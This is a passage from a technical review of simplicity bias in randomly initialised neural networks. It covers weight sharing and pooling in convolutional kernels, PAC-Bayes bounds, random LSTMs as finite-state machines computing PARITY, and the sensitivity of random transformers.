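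A flattened network with wraparound padding keeps the symmetry in its distribution over functions, although the individual functions need not be symmetric as they are in a pooled network. Rotating the input has the same effect as permuting the readout weights, which are drawn independently from one distribution. Any function f therefore has the same probability as the function obtained by rotating its inputs, and all seven dictators are equally likely. The prior of a fully connected network has a stronger symmetry, since any reordering of the input bits leaves it unchanged.

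### Weight sharing in very wide networks

*Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao et al., 2018) proves that, as the number of channels in every hidden layer goes to infinity, a network's outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. This holds for networks with filter weights drawn from a Gaussian whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of channels. The proof covers wraparound, zero and no padding, any stride, and networks with or without average pooling.

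In the limit, the network's outputs on the 128 strings of 7 bits are jointly Gaussian, and their signs give the truth table. Their 128 × 128 covariance matrix, called the kernel, determines P(f) for every function f.

The calculation goes layer by layer. For two strings x and x′ and two positions α and α′, let K(α, α′) be the average over channels of the activation at α on x times the activation at α′ on x′. To get from one layer to the next, one averages K(α + β, α′ + β) over the offsets β in the filter, multiplies by the weight variance σ_w² and adds the threshold variance σ_b². The result is the covariance of the weighted sums, and the expected product of their values after the nonlinear function gives the new K. With d positions, the two readouts then lead to different kernels:

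Flattened: C(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w² / d) × Σ K(α, α), summed over positions α

Average-pooled: C(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w² / d²) × Σ K(α, α′), summed over all pairs of positions

A flattened readout gives each position its own independent weight. The product of two different positions' weights averages to zero, so the covariances between positions drop out of the kernel. Weight sharing affects only these covariances, which are zero in a locally connected network. The terms K(α, α) are the same in both networks. Without pooling, the convolutional and locally connected networks therefore have the same kernel, and in the limit each Boolean function has the same probability under both.

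With pooling, a single readout weight multiplies the whole sum over positions, and the output covariance includes the covariances between positions. Rotating x only reorders the terms of the sum, so a string and its rotation have equal outputs. Pooling a locally connected network does not make these outputs equal. Novak and colleagues show that it gives the same prior as a convolutional network with a flattened readout, up to a scale factor.

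This equality holds in the limit but fails badly in tiny networks. An example is a network with a single channel of width one, a flattened readout, input bits of 0 and 1, ReLU units and no threshold terms. In the convolutional network, one shared weight determines whether the channel is active at all seven positions or at none. In the locally connected network, each position is active independently with probability 1/2. The probability that exactly one position is active is then 7/128, and the network is a dictator if that position's readout weight is positive, so dictators have a combined probability of at least 2.7%. In the convolutional network, a dictator requires one positive readout weight that exceeds the combined size of six negative ones, and the combined probability of dictators is at most 0.4%.

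Pooled kernels take a lot of computation for images, because the calculation for each pair of images uses every pair of pixel positions, and a 32 × 32 image has over a million. Novak and colleagues therefore estimate the kernel by drawing random finite networks and averaging the products of their activations. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, predictions from the pooled kernel were consistently more accurate than those from the flattened ones, though trained networks can do better than the infinite-channel limit. Inputs of 7 bits have only 49 pairs of positions, so an exact kernel for the whole Boolean cube would be easy to compute. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) also uses kernels to study the two operations, an approach that does not require counting functions.

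### The 2018 sampling experiment on images

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the only published test of simplicity bias in randomly drawn convolutional networks that plots probability against complexity. In this short experiment, the network had four convolutional layers of 200 filters, with filter sizes alternating between 2 × 2 and 5 × 5, and a fully connected output unit. They describe no pooling. They drew the weights 250 times and recorded the label, 0 or 1, that each resulting network gave to each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images.

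There are 2^1000 possible labellings, about 10^301, which is far too many to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats. The researchers instead calculated each labelling's probability from the Gaussian process of the infinitely wide network. They compared it with the critical sample ratio, a complexity measure defined here as the fraction of images with a differently labelled input within a fixed distance. They report that the two correlate strongly, with simpler labellings more likely.

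This result has three limitations. First, the probabilities are estimates, and the direct check of Gaussian-process probabilities against counted frequencies used a fully connected network and only 10 images of handwritten digits. Second, on sets of 1,000 images, two methods of approximating the log-probability differed by up to about 10%, which for a log-probability of −300 changes the probability by a factor of about 10^13. Third, by the theorem on weight sharing, an infinitely wide network without pooling has the same kernel whether or not it shares weights, so the experiment provides evidence about the effects of windows and depth but not of weight sharing.

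In the same paper, the researchers also replaced a growing share of the correct labels with random ones in training sets of 10,000 images. As the share grew, the estimated probability that a random convolutional network produces all the labels fell by many orders of magnitude. Structured labellings are thus much more probable than scrambled ones under this prior, as they are in fully connected networks.

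Bounds calculated from the convolutional estimates were more sensitive to the spread of the weights and bias terms than those from the fully connected estimates. Fully connected ReLU networks are insensitive to weight scale on 7-bit inputs, but this may not hold for convolutional networks.

### From probabilities to generalization bounds

Valle Pérez and colleagues turned these probabilities into limits on the error that a network makes on new images. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all m training images correctly. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that compares a learner with a prior fixed in advance, then limits the expected error ε of a function drawn from the prior among those that fit the training set:

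−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails because of an unlucky training set. A larger P(S) lowers the bound, and the ratio of two values of P(S) can be calculated from two published bounds with the same m and δ. The last column below is derived this way from the figures that Valle Pérez and colleagues give for 10,000 training images. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, with the ten classes merged into two.

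| Images | Error, convolutional | Error, fully connected | Bound, convolutional | Bound, fully connected | P(S), convolutional over fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.134 | 0.169 | about 10^180 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.175 | 0.188 | about 10^70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.341 | 0.485 | 0.518 | about 10^290 |

The ratios are very large because they multiply over 10,000 images. The CIFAR-10 ratio is about 1.07 per image. A bound of 0.5 corresponds to the probability of getting the labels from fair coin tosses, so the fully connected prior gives the CIFAR-10 labels a slightly lower probability than coin tosses would. The comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution, because the convolutional network had four hidden layers while the fully connected network had one, and their weight spreads differed by a factor of ten. On Fashion-MNIST, the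 convolutional network has the lower bound but a marginally higher error.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, varied only the pooling. They trained a four-layer network with 1,024 filters per layer on 1,000 images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, again with two classes. One version had no pooling. The other two, one with max pooling and one with average pooling, pooled over windows of size 2 after every layer and then globally before the output unit. They estimated the kernel from random finite networks, using 100 networks for a training set of this size, and computed the bound from a version of the same theorem that holds for most individual functions.

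The network without pooling had the highest error, followed by max pooling and then average pooling, and the bounds followed the same order. Because the bound falls as P(S) rises, the estimated probability of the correct labels was highest under average pooling and lowest without pooling. Valle-Pérez and Louis plot these values without stating them in the text, and present the ordering as a result for this dataset. The experiment changes local and global pooling together, so their effects on the probability cannot be separated. The exact symmetry argument applies only loosely because the layers alternate between zero padding and no padding.

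The inference from a higher P(S) to a lower error is also open to dispute. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that the leading PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only limited connections to generalization and to P(S), which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that plain convolutional and fully connected networks often have large errors that their bound does not always capture, and they left both out of their main comparison of architectures. The pooling result is good evidence that pooling moves probability towards the labels of one set of images, but weaker evidence that this shift is why the pooled networks made fewer errors.

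## Recurrence and gating: what random LSTMs compute

An LSTM reuses the same weights at every position, as a convolutional network does, but it also carries a state from each position to the next, so its output can depend on order. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, point out that LSTMs can express every regular language (any set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize), including PARITY. LSTMs lack the symmetry that gives dictators probability zero in a pooled convolutional network. The remaining question is how random weights distribute probability over the functions.

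### How an LSTM reads a string

An LSTM holds two lists of numbers, the cell c and the visible state h, which usually both start at zero. For each new bit it computes its three gates and a candidate g between −1 and 1. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o each apply the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) to a weighted sum of the new input and the previous h, plus a threshold term. The candidate applies tanh to a sum of the same kind. The update is then

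c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

with each unit of the state multiplied separately. After the last bit, a final layer turns h into a 0 or a 1.

Large weights push most gates close to 0 or 1. In an LSTM of width 256 with weights drawn uniformly from [−10, 10], if half of the values in h are near 0 and the other half near ±0.76 (tanh(±1)), the sum that a gate receives from h alone has a standard deviation of about 50. A gate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 whenever its sum is beyond ±4.6, so more than 90% of the gates are practically open or shut. Under Xavier normal weights, the sum has a standard deviation of about 1, and roughly two thirds of the gates lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

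When all gates are saturated and the candidate is +1 or −1, each unit of the cell has only four possible updates.

| Forget gate | Input gate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the old value |
| 0 | 1 | +1 or −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | the old value plus or minus 1 |

The cell then holds whole numbers and can take only finitely many values on strings of n bits. The network is therefore a finite-state machine, which has a finite set of states, a start state, a rule giving the next state for each state and input symbol, and an output for each state. On strings of unlimited length, a unit in the mode shown in the table's last row may need infinitely many states, because it counts and the count can grow without limit.

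Other work supports the comparison, though none of it concerns large random LSTMs. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) constructs recurrent networks from hard-threshold (on-or-off) units, using one unit for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that networks trained with noise in their units jump between clusters of activity as a finite-state machine does between states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) extracted such machines from a recurrent ReLU network by treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. When the initial random weights were small, the machine extracted before training had few states.

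### The two-state machine for PARITY

PARITY needs only two states, which record whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | 1 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 |

On the string 01101, the machine passes through the states even, odd, even, even and odd, so it outputs 0. Grosse writes the same rule as arithmetic in the university slides *CSC321 Lecture 15*, where each new parity bit is the exclusive-or of the input and the previous parity bit.

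A single LSTM unit can compute PARITY. For input bit x, let the forget gate be σ(5 − 10x), the input gate σ(10x − 5), the output gate σ(10) and the candidate tanh(1 − 10h). On a 0 the unit keeps its value, and on a 1 it replaces the value with one of opposite sign. If the final layer gives 1 when h is below 0.3, the network computes PARITY on all 32 strings of 5 bits. On 01101 the cell takes the values 0.01, 0.73, −0.99, −0.98 and 0.99, and the positive last value means the number of 1s is odd.

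Every weight in this example lies inside [−10, 10], and most need not be exact. The gate weights need the right signs and must be large enough to saturate the gates, and the candidate needs a strongly negative weight on h. A whole region of weight space therefore computes PARITY, which gives the function a noticeable probability under random weights.

### Sensitivity under large weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that LSTMs with weights drawn from uniform or Gaussian distributions compute functions of clearly higher sensitivity than transformers do, though still below the uniform baseline of 1/2. Even transformers with 12 layers are more biased towards low sensitivity than recurrent networks with one layer.

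The mean sensitivity of LSTMs, which hardly changes with width, also remains quite high on strings of up to 200 bits. A rough calculation shows what this requires. Take a machine with m states, random transitions and random outputs. Flipping one bit usually sends it to a different state, but at each later step the two paths merge with probability about 1/m, and after that the flip has no effect. If the paths stay apart to the end, the outputs differ half of the time. The normalized sensitivity is then about

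S ≈ (1/2n) × Σ (1 − 1/m)^j, summed over j from 1 to n

With 8 states, this calculation gives a sensitivity of 0.16 on strings of 20 bits and 0.02 on strings of 200. With 256 states, the number that eight on-off units provide, it gives 0.48 and 0.35. An LSTM that stays sensitive at length 200 therefore cannot resemble a randomly wired machine with a handful of states. Narrow LSTMs, such as those in the PARITY count below, can be described as small finite-state machines, but a wide LSTM is closer to a machine with a very large number of states. The calculation also shows that sensitivity can end up below 1/2 because the effects of some flips disappear before the string ends.

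Mingard and colleagues proved that the prior of fully connected tanh networks with chaotic weights becomes uniform as depth goes to infinity. String length in a recurrent network is similar to depth, because the same layer acts once per bit. But the last few bits pass through only a few steps however long the string is, so the proof does not apply. The measured sensitivities also provide no evidence that LSTMs reach the uniform baseline.

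### Small weights, GRUs and plain recurrent networks

Under Xavier initialization, Bhattamishra and colleagues found low sensitivity in LSTMs too, though somewhat higher than in transformers. Hahn and colleagues had already found a similar bias in LSTMs with weights of this scale. They drew LSTMs with 128 and 256 hidden units, using Gaussian weights of variance 1/d or uniform weights between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of hidden units, and ran them on all 7-bit strings. They measured average block sensitivity, which counts how many separate groups of bits can each change the output when flipped. Random truth tables cluster tightly around 4.5, and the random LSTMs were consistently lower.

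For each network, the researchers chose the output threshold that made the two labels as balanced as possible. A network that nearly always gives the same answer has low sensitivity for that reason alone. Balancing the labels largely rules out this explanation, so the bias they found goes beyond a preference for unbalanced outputs.

A result from random-matrix theory offers an explanation for the difference between small and large weights. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the standard deviation of the recurrent weights as g/√N for N units, and call g the gain. With no input and no threshold terms, every gate of an LSTM sits at 1/2 when the state is near zero. One step then multiplies a small cell state by the matrix

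J = (1/2) I + (g/4) U

where I is the identity matrix and U is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 1 in the complex plane. The largest eigenvalue of J is about 1/2 + g/4. It reaches 1 at g = 2. Below that value small differences between two states die out, and above it they grow. In simulations of both LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler gated design with two gates, the growth rate of small differences crossed zero at g ≈ 2.

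Xavier normal weights have a gain of 1, well inside the orderly range. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.75, so the effect of a flipped bit shrinks to about 6% after ten more steps and 0.3% after twenty, and the output depends mostly on the last few bits. Uniform weights from [−10, 10] have a gain of 16 at width 8 and 92 at width 256, far into the chaotic range. The theory ignores the input bits, which change the gates at every step, so it explains the direction of the difference but not the exact sensitivities.

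It also suggests that the Xavier result depends on how the thresholds are initialised. According to *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies* (2026), the usual practice is to start the forget gate's threshold term at 1 and the others at 0. The forget gate is then 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the formula of Fioratti and colleagues gives a critical gain of about 1.08. At a gain of 1 the largest eigenvalue is 0.98, and a small difference keeps about 68% of its size after twenty steps. These LSTMs could be noticeably more sensitive than those with zero thresholds, but the published histograms do not test this.

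Bhattamishra and colleagues said they would mention any case where GRUs or plain recurrent networks with tanh units behaved differently from LSTMs, but they describe none for random weights and give no separate figures. The theory predicts that plain networks should be the most sensitive of the three under Xavier weights. A plain tanh network has no gates to damp its state, so its critical gain is 1 and Xavier weights put it right at the boundary, whereas the gated designs with zero thresholds are well below theirs.

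### The PARITY count

Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled 10 million LSTMs with two layers and 8 hidden units, drawing the weights from a uniform distribution, and counted how many computed PARITY on 5-bit strings. About 330 networks did, or 1 in 30,000, which is enough to estimate the probability to within about 5%.

| | PARITY networks in 10 million draws | Probability of PARITY | Compared with the baseline |
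|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0.002 expected | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 1 |
| LSTMs | about 330 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | about 143,000 times |
| Transformers | 0 | below 3 × 10^-7 | below about 1,300 times |

The last column differs from the published comparison, which puts the baseline at "less than 1 in two billion" and PARITY at more than 60,000 times likelier in random LSTMs. The published figures would fit a count that accepts either PARITY or its negation, which doubles the baseline to 1 in 2.1 billion. PARITY would then be about 72,000 times as likely in random LSTMs as under the baseline, and the limit for transformers would be about 640 times the baseline. Under either count, PARITY is far more common in random LSTMs than in random truth tables.

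PARITY is at least 110 times rarer in the sampled transformers than in the sampled LSTMs. None of the sampled transformers computed it, but because of the detection limit, this does not show that transformers compute PARITY less often than chance would predict. The ratio may not hold for other networks, since both kinds used wide uniform weights, and Bhattamishra and colleagues give the size of the LSTMs but not of the transformers. Nobody has repeated the count with Xavier weights, but LSTMs have low sensitivity under those weights, which suggests that PARITY would be rarer.

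### Guessing recurrent weights in the 1990s

Researchers noticed the same richness in recurrent networks long before they asked about priors. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) reported that randomly guessing weights solved several benchmark problems faster than the learning algorithms those benchmarks were meant to showcase. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) gave the details in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*. They repeatedly drew all the weights of a plain recurrent network from [−100, 100] until it correctly classified 100 training strings, each 500 to 600 symbols long. In every simulation, the resulting network correctly classified at least 99% of 100 new strings.

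The table gives the average number of guesses for four tasks, which is roughly the inverse of a solution's probability. Three of the tasks come from the Tomita grammars, a set of small regular languages. The numbers of states follow from the definitions of the languages.

| Task | States in the smallest machine | Guesses, one to three hidden units | Guesses, ten hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones (Tomita 1) | 2 | 182 | 288 |
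| PARITY | 2 | 2,906 | 2,797 |
| The pair 10 repeated (Tomita 2) | 3 | 1,511 | 17,953 |
| No three zeros in a row (Tomita 4) | 4 | 13,833 | 35,610 |

For the Tomita grammars, the probability falls in both kinds of network as the number of states rises. This is the closest published result to a relation between probability and complexity for recurrent networks, but it rests on a few tasks, averages of ten or more simulations, and small networks whose size varied from task to task. PARITY took more guesses than the other two-state language. When the researchers removed the connections from each hidden unit to itself, leaving the previous output as the main store of information, PARITY took only 250 guesses on average.

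Schmidhuber and colleagues concluded that the solutions to many such benchmarks are dense in weight space. However, adding noise to the input raised the number of guesses needed for PARITY from 2,906 to 41,400, and they warned that guessing weights from [−0.1, 0.1] may give quite different results from guessing from [−5, 5]. They did not consider guessing usable on realistic tasks, which need many weights or precise ones. Their networks had no gates, and a network counted as a hit if it was right on a sample of strings rather than a whole truth table, so their 1 in 250 is not directly comparable with the LSTMs' 1 in 30,000.

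### Whether PARITY is simple

Random LSTMs compute PARITY about 100,000 times more often than chance. This looks like a bias towards complexity if complexity is measured by sensitivity, but towards simplicity if it is measured by program length. Even so, only one random LSTM in 30,000 computes PARITY, too few to show in a histogram, so the average sensitivity can still be below 1/2.

In the coding argument behind the exponential bound, the codeword for PARITY is about 15 bits long for these LSTMs and at least 21 bits long for the sampled transformers, compared with 32 bits for every function under the uniform baseline. Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for truth tables of only 32 bits that constant can be as large as these differences, so which functions count as simple can depend on the machine.

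With a fixed start state, there are 64 two-state machines, from 16 choices of transitions and 4 of outputs. On 5-bit strings, 44 of them compute a constant function. Two compute PARITY, one by tracking the ones and the other by tracking the zeros. Two copy the last bit. None copies the first bit, because that needs a third state to tell the start of the string from the rest. A random two-state machine is therefore strongly biased towards constants, but PARITY is as likely as the last-bit dictator, and the first-bit dictator has probability zero even though both dictators have the same sensitivity.

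The same reasoning applies to a parity over 4 chosen bits out of 40. It has a tenth of the sensitivity of the full PARITY, but a machine that reads from left to right must also keep track of its position, which can take up to about 80 states. Bhattamishra and colleagues make this point about automata and sparse parities, and in their training experiments LSTMs learned the full PARITY on 40 bits but overfitted the sparse one. *Neural Redshift* (2024) extends the idea to network design in general. It includes an architecture built to have no preference for any frequency when its functions are written as sums of waves, so a design can lack this kind of bias.

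The PARITY count alone cannot show that LSTMs favour PARITY among functions of similar program length. A strongly biased prior makes many functions more likely than they would be under a uniform prior, and the study gives no counts for the constants, the dictators or AND. If random LSTMs followed the Zipf law seen in fully connected networks, a function with probability 1 in 30,000 would rank only about 1,350th among the functions of 5 bits.

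As of October 2026, nobody appears to have plotted P(f) against complexity for LSTMs, as Mingard and colleagues did for the perceptron on 7 bits. The experiment would take little compute on 5 bits. Ranking all the functions computed by 10 million random LSTMs, the same number that the PARITY search required, would show whether probability falls exponentially with LZ complexity and whether PARITY lies on the trend or far above it.

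## Attention: what random transformers compute

Each position in a transformer attends to all the others at once, whereas an LSTM carries a state from bit to bit. Several layers of attention let the network combine this information. Random transformers compute functions of even lower sensitivity than random LSTMs do, and the main difficulty is identifying these functions.

### From a bit string to a label

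The transformers in both main studies read a string of n bits and one extra symbol. Each symbol starts as a list of D numbers, the sum of a vector e for the symbol and a vector p for its position:

y_i = e(x_i) + p(i)

In each layer, position i gives every position j a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

a_ij = (K y_j) · (Q y_i)

b_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ exp(a_im), summed over all positions m

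c_i = Σ b_ij V y_j, summed over all positions j

K, Q and V are weight matrices. A layer usually has several sets of them, called heads. In the version that Kövér and colleagues describe, the averages from all heads pass through a small fully connected network, and a residual connection adds the result to the old vector y_i. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the extra symbol by readout weights, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive.

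Position vectors let attention compute a dictator. Suppose the extra symbol gives the first of seven bits a score of 5 and every other position, including its own, a score of 0. The first bit then receives 95.5% of the attention, and the other six bits together receive less than 4%. If V maps 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, a threshold of 0.5 recovers the first bit on all 128 strings.

Without position vectors, a transformer's output depends only on k, the number of ones in its n-bit input, whatever its weights. All positions that hold a 0 start with the same vector, as do all positions that hold a 1. Every sum over positions therefore has k equal terms for the ones, n − k equal terms for the zeros and one term for the extra symbol. Positions with equal vectors receive equal updates, so they remain equal in every layer. On 7 bits, k takes 8 values, so such a transformer can compute at most 2^8 = 256 functions,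 including MAJORITY but not the dictators. A convolutional network with filters of width one and global average pooling has the same limit.

Random position vectors make the dictators possible again and give each the same probability. When the vectors are drawn independently from one distribution, as in the Xavier experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, reordering the input bits has the same effect as reordering the draws. Reordering a function's inputs therefore doesn't change its probability, as in a fully connected network. This symmetry does not hold exactly for the fixed sine-wave vectors of Kövér and colleagues, so the first bit and the fiftieth may have different chances of dominating the output.

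### The 2022 histograms

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the sensitivity of random transformers was heavily skewed towards very low values compared with LSTMs under the wide uniform and Gaussian weights. The gap was smaller under the two Xavier schemes. Transformers had lower sensitivity than LSTMs both in the pooled histograms and at the fixed size of two layers and width 256, so the choice of sizes does not explain the difference.

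They also varied one property at a time, with uniform weights:

| Change | Random transformers | Random LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | Sensitivity rises, but 12 layers still leave a heavy skew to low values | Sensitivity rises |
| Greater width | Sensitivity falls | Little change |
| Longer strings | Average sensitivity falls | Stays quite high up to 200 bits |

On 20-bit inputs, the length used in most of the main results, almost any network differs from the uniform baseline. The normalized sensitivity of a random truth table has a standard deviation of 1 / (2 √(n 2^(n−1))), which is 0.00015 at this length. A network with a sensitivity of 0.49 is therefore about 65 standard deviations below the baseline mean of 0.5. By this measure, the LSTMs differ from the baseline as clearly as the transformers do.

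On 7-bit strings, sensitivity correlates with label entropy, critical sample ratio and sum-of-products size, and Bhattamishra and colleagues describe random transformers as more biased towards low complexity in general. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If a function outputs 1 on a fraction p of strings, then S(f) ≤ 2p, because every change of output involves one string with output 1, and each such string has only n neighbours. Likewise, S(f) ≤ 2(1 − p). A function with S(f) = 0.5 therefore has p between 0.25 and 0.75, and a label entropy of at least 0.81. The critical sample ratio is also at least S(f).

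A function with high sensitivity must have high entropy, but one with low sensitivity can have any entropy from 0 to 1, the value for a dictator function.

### Sensitivity profiles on 100 bits

Functions with the same average sensitivity can differ in how their sensitivity varies from string to string. A function on 100 bits with an average sensitivity of 1 might have sensitivity 1 on every string, like a dictator, or sensitivity 50 on 2% of strings and 0 on the rest. Kövér and colleagues therefore measured the full sensitivity profile in their June 2026 study.

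The experiment used 10 sets of 10,000 random 100-bit strings for each of four weight schemes, with 50 random transformers of 2 to 6 layers per set. Flipping each bit of each string in turn takes about a million evaluations per network.

Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near 0, and the average sensitivities clustered tightly near 0. The uniform and Gaussian weights were a tenth as large as in 2022, so the skew toward low sensitivity appears at two different weight scales. The sensitivity of LSTMs, by contrast, changes greatly between wide and Xavier weights.

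The profile distinguishes sensitivity 0 from sensitivity 1, which the 2022 histograms could not do. A dictator has sensitivity 1 on every string. On 100 bits its normalized sensitivity is 0.01, which a histogram could easily merge with zero. Strings of sensitivity 0 cannot come from dictators or from the parity of any fixed, nonempty set of bits, so if they make up most of the sample, these networks mostly compute other functions.

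Kövér and colleagues sampled 500 networks per scheme, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that transformers of high average sensitivity occupy a vanishingly small volume of weight space. A kind of network that never appears in 500 draws could still make up 0.6% of the distribution, and some networks of higher sensitivity did appear. The researchers cut off the vertical axis of their plots to make them visible.

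### How many of these functions are constant

A network that always gives the same answer has sensitivity 0 on every string. The histograms and profiles would look much as they do if most random transformers were constant or gave one answer on nearly all strings. Neither study reports the share of constant functions.

A sensitivity value still limits how balanced a function can be. Take two random strings x and y, and turn x into y by replacing its bits one at a time with those of y. Each replacement changes the bit with probability 1/2, and the string is uniformly random at every step, so the expected number of output changes along the way is half the average sensitivity. If f(x) and f(y) differ, the output must have changed at least once, and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Hence

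average sensitivity ≥ 4p(1 − p)

| Average sensitivity | Normalized, 20 bits | Normalized, 100 bits | Largest possible share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50% |

A transformer on 20-bit strings with a normalized sensitivity below 0.05 cannot give each answer on exactly half of the strings, and one below 0.005 gives the same answer on more than 97% of them. The lowest bars of the published histograms therefore consist of nearly constant functions. Counting the networks below a given value would require the exact bar heights, which neither study gives in its text.

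A stripped-down transformer shows how large the share could be. Suppose that the extra symbol spreads its attention evenly over the n bits, and that the network has no position vectors, no fully connected part and no normalization. For a string with k ones, the output before thresholding is

T(k) = C + ((n − k)A + kB) / n

A and B are the contributions of a 0 and a 1, and C is the contribution of the extra symbol's own vector, which the residual connection carries to the readout. C is the same for every string. Let A, B and C be independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. The function is constant if C + A and C + B have the same sign, which happens with probability 2/3 because the two sums have a correlation of 1/2. The pooled convolutional network discussed earlier has no term like C, and it is constant with probability 1/2.

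The remaining third compare the number of ones with a cutoff. On 100 bits, the cutoff lies between 40 and 60 in only 7% of all networks. The other 26% are not constant, but they give one label to at least 97% of strings. About 93% of all networks would therefore look constant or nearly constant on a sample of random strings. The mean average sensitivity over all networks is about 0.37 at any length, so the normalized value falls as 1/n.

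Real transformers have uneven attention, position vectors and normalization, so these figures are not estimates for them. The figures show that a network can mostly ignore its input and still have the published pattern, with a concentration at zero, a thin tail and a fall with length. Kövér and colleagues also prove that a transformer whose normalization includes a small positive constant, as theirs did in the experiments, cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin on long enough strings.

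Hahn and colleagues balanced the two labels for LSTMs, but neither transformer study reports doing so, so their results don't separate a bias toward low sensitivity from one toward low entropy. Moving the threshold to each random transformer's median output and measuring sensitivity again would take almost no extra compute. If the skew toward low sensitivity remained, the bias would go beyond a preference for one label.

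### Low sensitivity and sparsity

A bias towards low sensitivity need not be a bias towards functions of a few bits. Such k-sparse functions have low sensitivity on long strings, but so do some functions that depend on every bit. The AND of all 20 bits, for example, has an average sensitivity of 40/2^20, about 0.00004. Nearly constant functions like this one are not the only exceptions.

MAJORITY is a better counterexample because it is balanced. When n is odd, its average sensitivity is n times the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses split evenly, so the sensitivity grows like the square root of n.

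| Bits | Average sensitivity of MAJORITY | Normalized | Normalized sensitivity of a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.19 | 0.313 | 0.143 |
| 21 | 3.70 | 0.176 | 0.048 |
| 101 | 8.04 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 1,001 | 25.3 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The normalized value goes to zero even though every bit matters equally. No small set of bits predicts the output accurately. The best guess from k of the n bits is the majority among those k, and for long strings it is right with probability 1 − arccos(√(k/n)) / π. Reading a tenth of the bits gives 60% accuracy, and reaching 90% requires reading about nine tenths of them.

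MAJORITY would also look like a low-sensitivity function in a profile. On 100 bits, 84% of strings have sensitivity 0, and the remaining 16%, which have 50 or 51 ones, have sensitivity 50 or 51. A function can therefore count all its bits and still have zero sensitivity on most strings. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY at this length is about 8 out of 100. Kövér and colleagues describe the clustering of the averages without giving a number, so it is unclear whether 8 would count as near zero.

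What does follow from low average sensitivity is a result called Friedgut's junta theorem, which Bhattamishra and colleagues cite. Let f have average sensitivity a, and choose a tolerated error rate ε. There is then a function of at most

2^(Ca/ε)

bits that agrees with f on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs, where C is a fixed constant that does not depend on n. If the average sensitivity of a family of functions stays bounded as the strings get longer, every function in it is close to a sparse one. The sensitivity in the exponent is the unnormalized one. A normalized sensitivity that falls with length is not enough, since MAJORITY's also falls while its average sensitivity grows without limit.

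The theorem provides very little information at the string lengths used in the experiments. With an average sensitivity of 1 and a tolerated error of 10%, the bound would be 1,024 bits even if C were as small as 1, and the longest strings had only 200 bits. Being close to a sparse function also doesn't imply that a function uses any bits, because a constant is 0-sparse, and any function that gives the same label to 95% of strings is within 5% of a constant.

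Average sensitivity is more informative when a function is known to be balanced, meaning that it has equally many zeros and ones. A balanced function has average sensitivity at least 1, and only the dictators and their negations reach that value. If random transformers computed balanced functions with average sensitivities barely above 1, those functions would be close to dictators or their negations. An average sensitivity below 1 indicates an unbalanced function, and a value of several units is consistent with both sparse functions and counting functions. The published histograms do not separate these cases. A direct test would flip each bit separately and record how often the output changes, which gives n numbers per network instead of one. A sparse function has a few large values and the rest zero, whereas MAJORITY has n equal values.

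### What untrained language models generate

Two further studies instead examine the complexity of random transformers through the sequences that untrained language models generate. Both use GPT-2, a 2019 transformer that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Feeding each prediction back as input produces a sequence.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures how often transformers with random weights generate each of the 1,024 binary sequences of length ten, using many draws of the weights and one sequence per draw. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Only 52 of the sequences have a complexity of 5 or less, so a fair coin rarely produces one. The transformers generated low-complexity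 sequences with exponentially higher probability, and pretrained GPT-2 models showed a still stronger preference for them.

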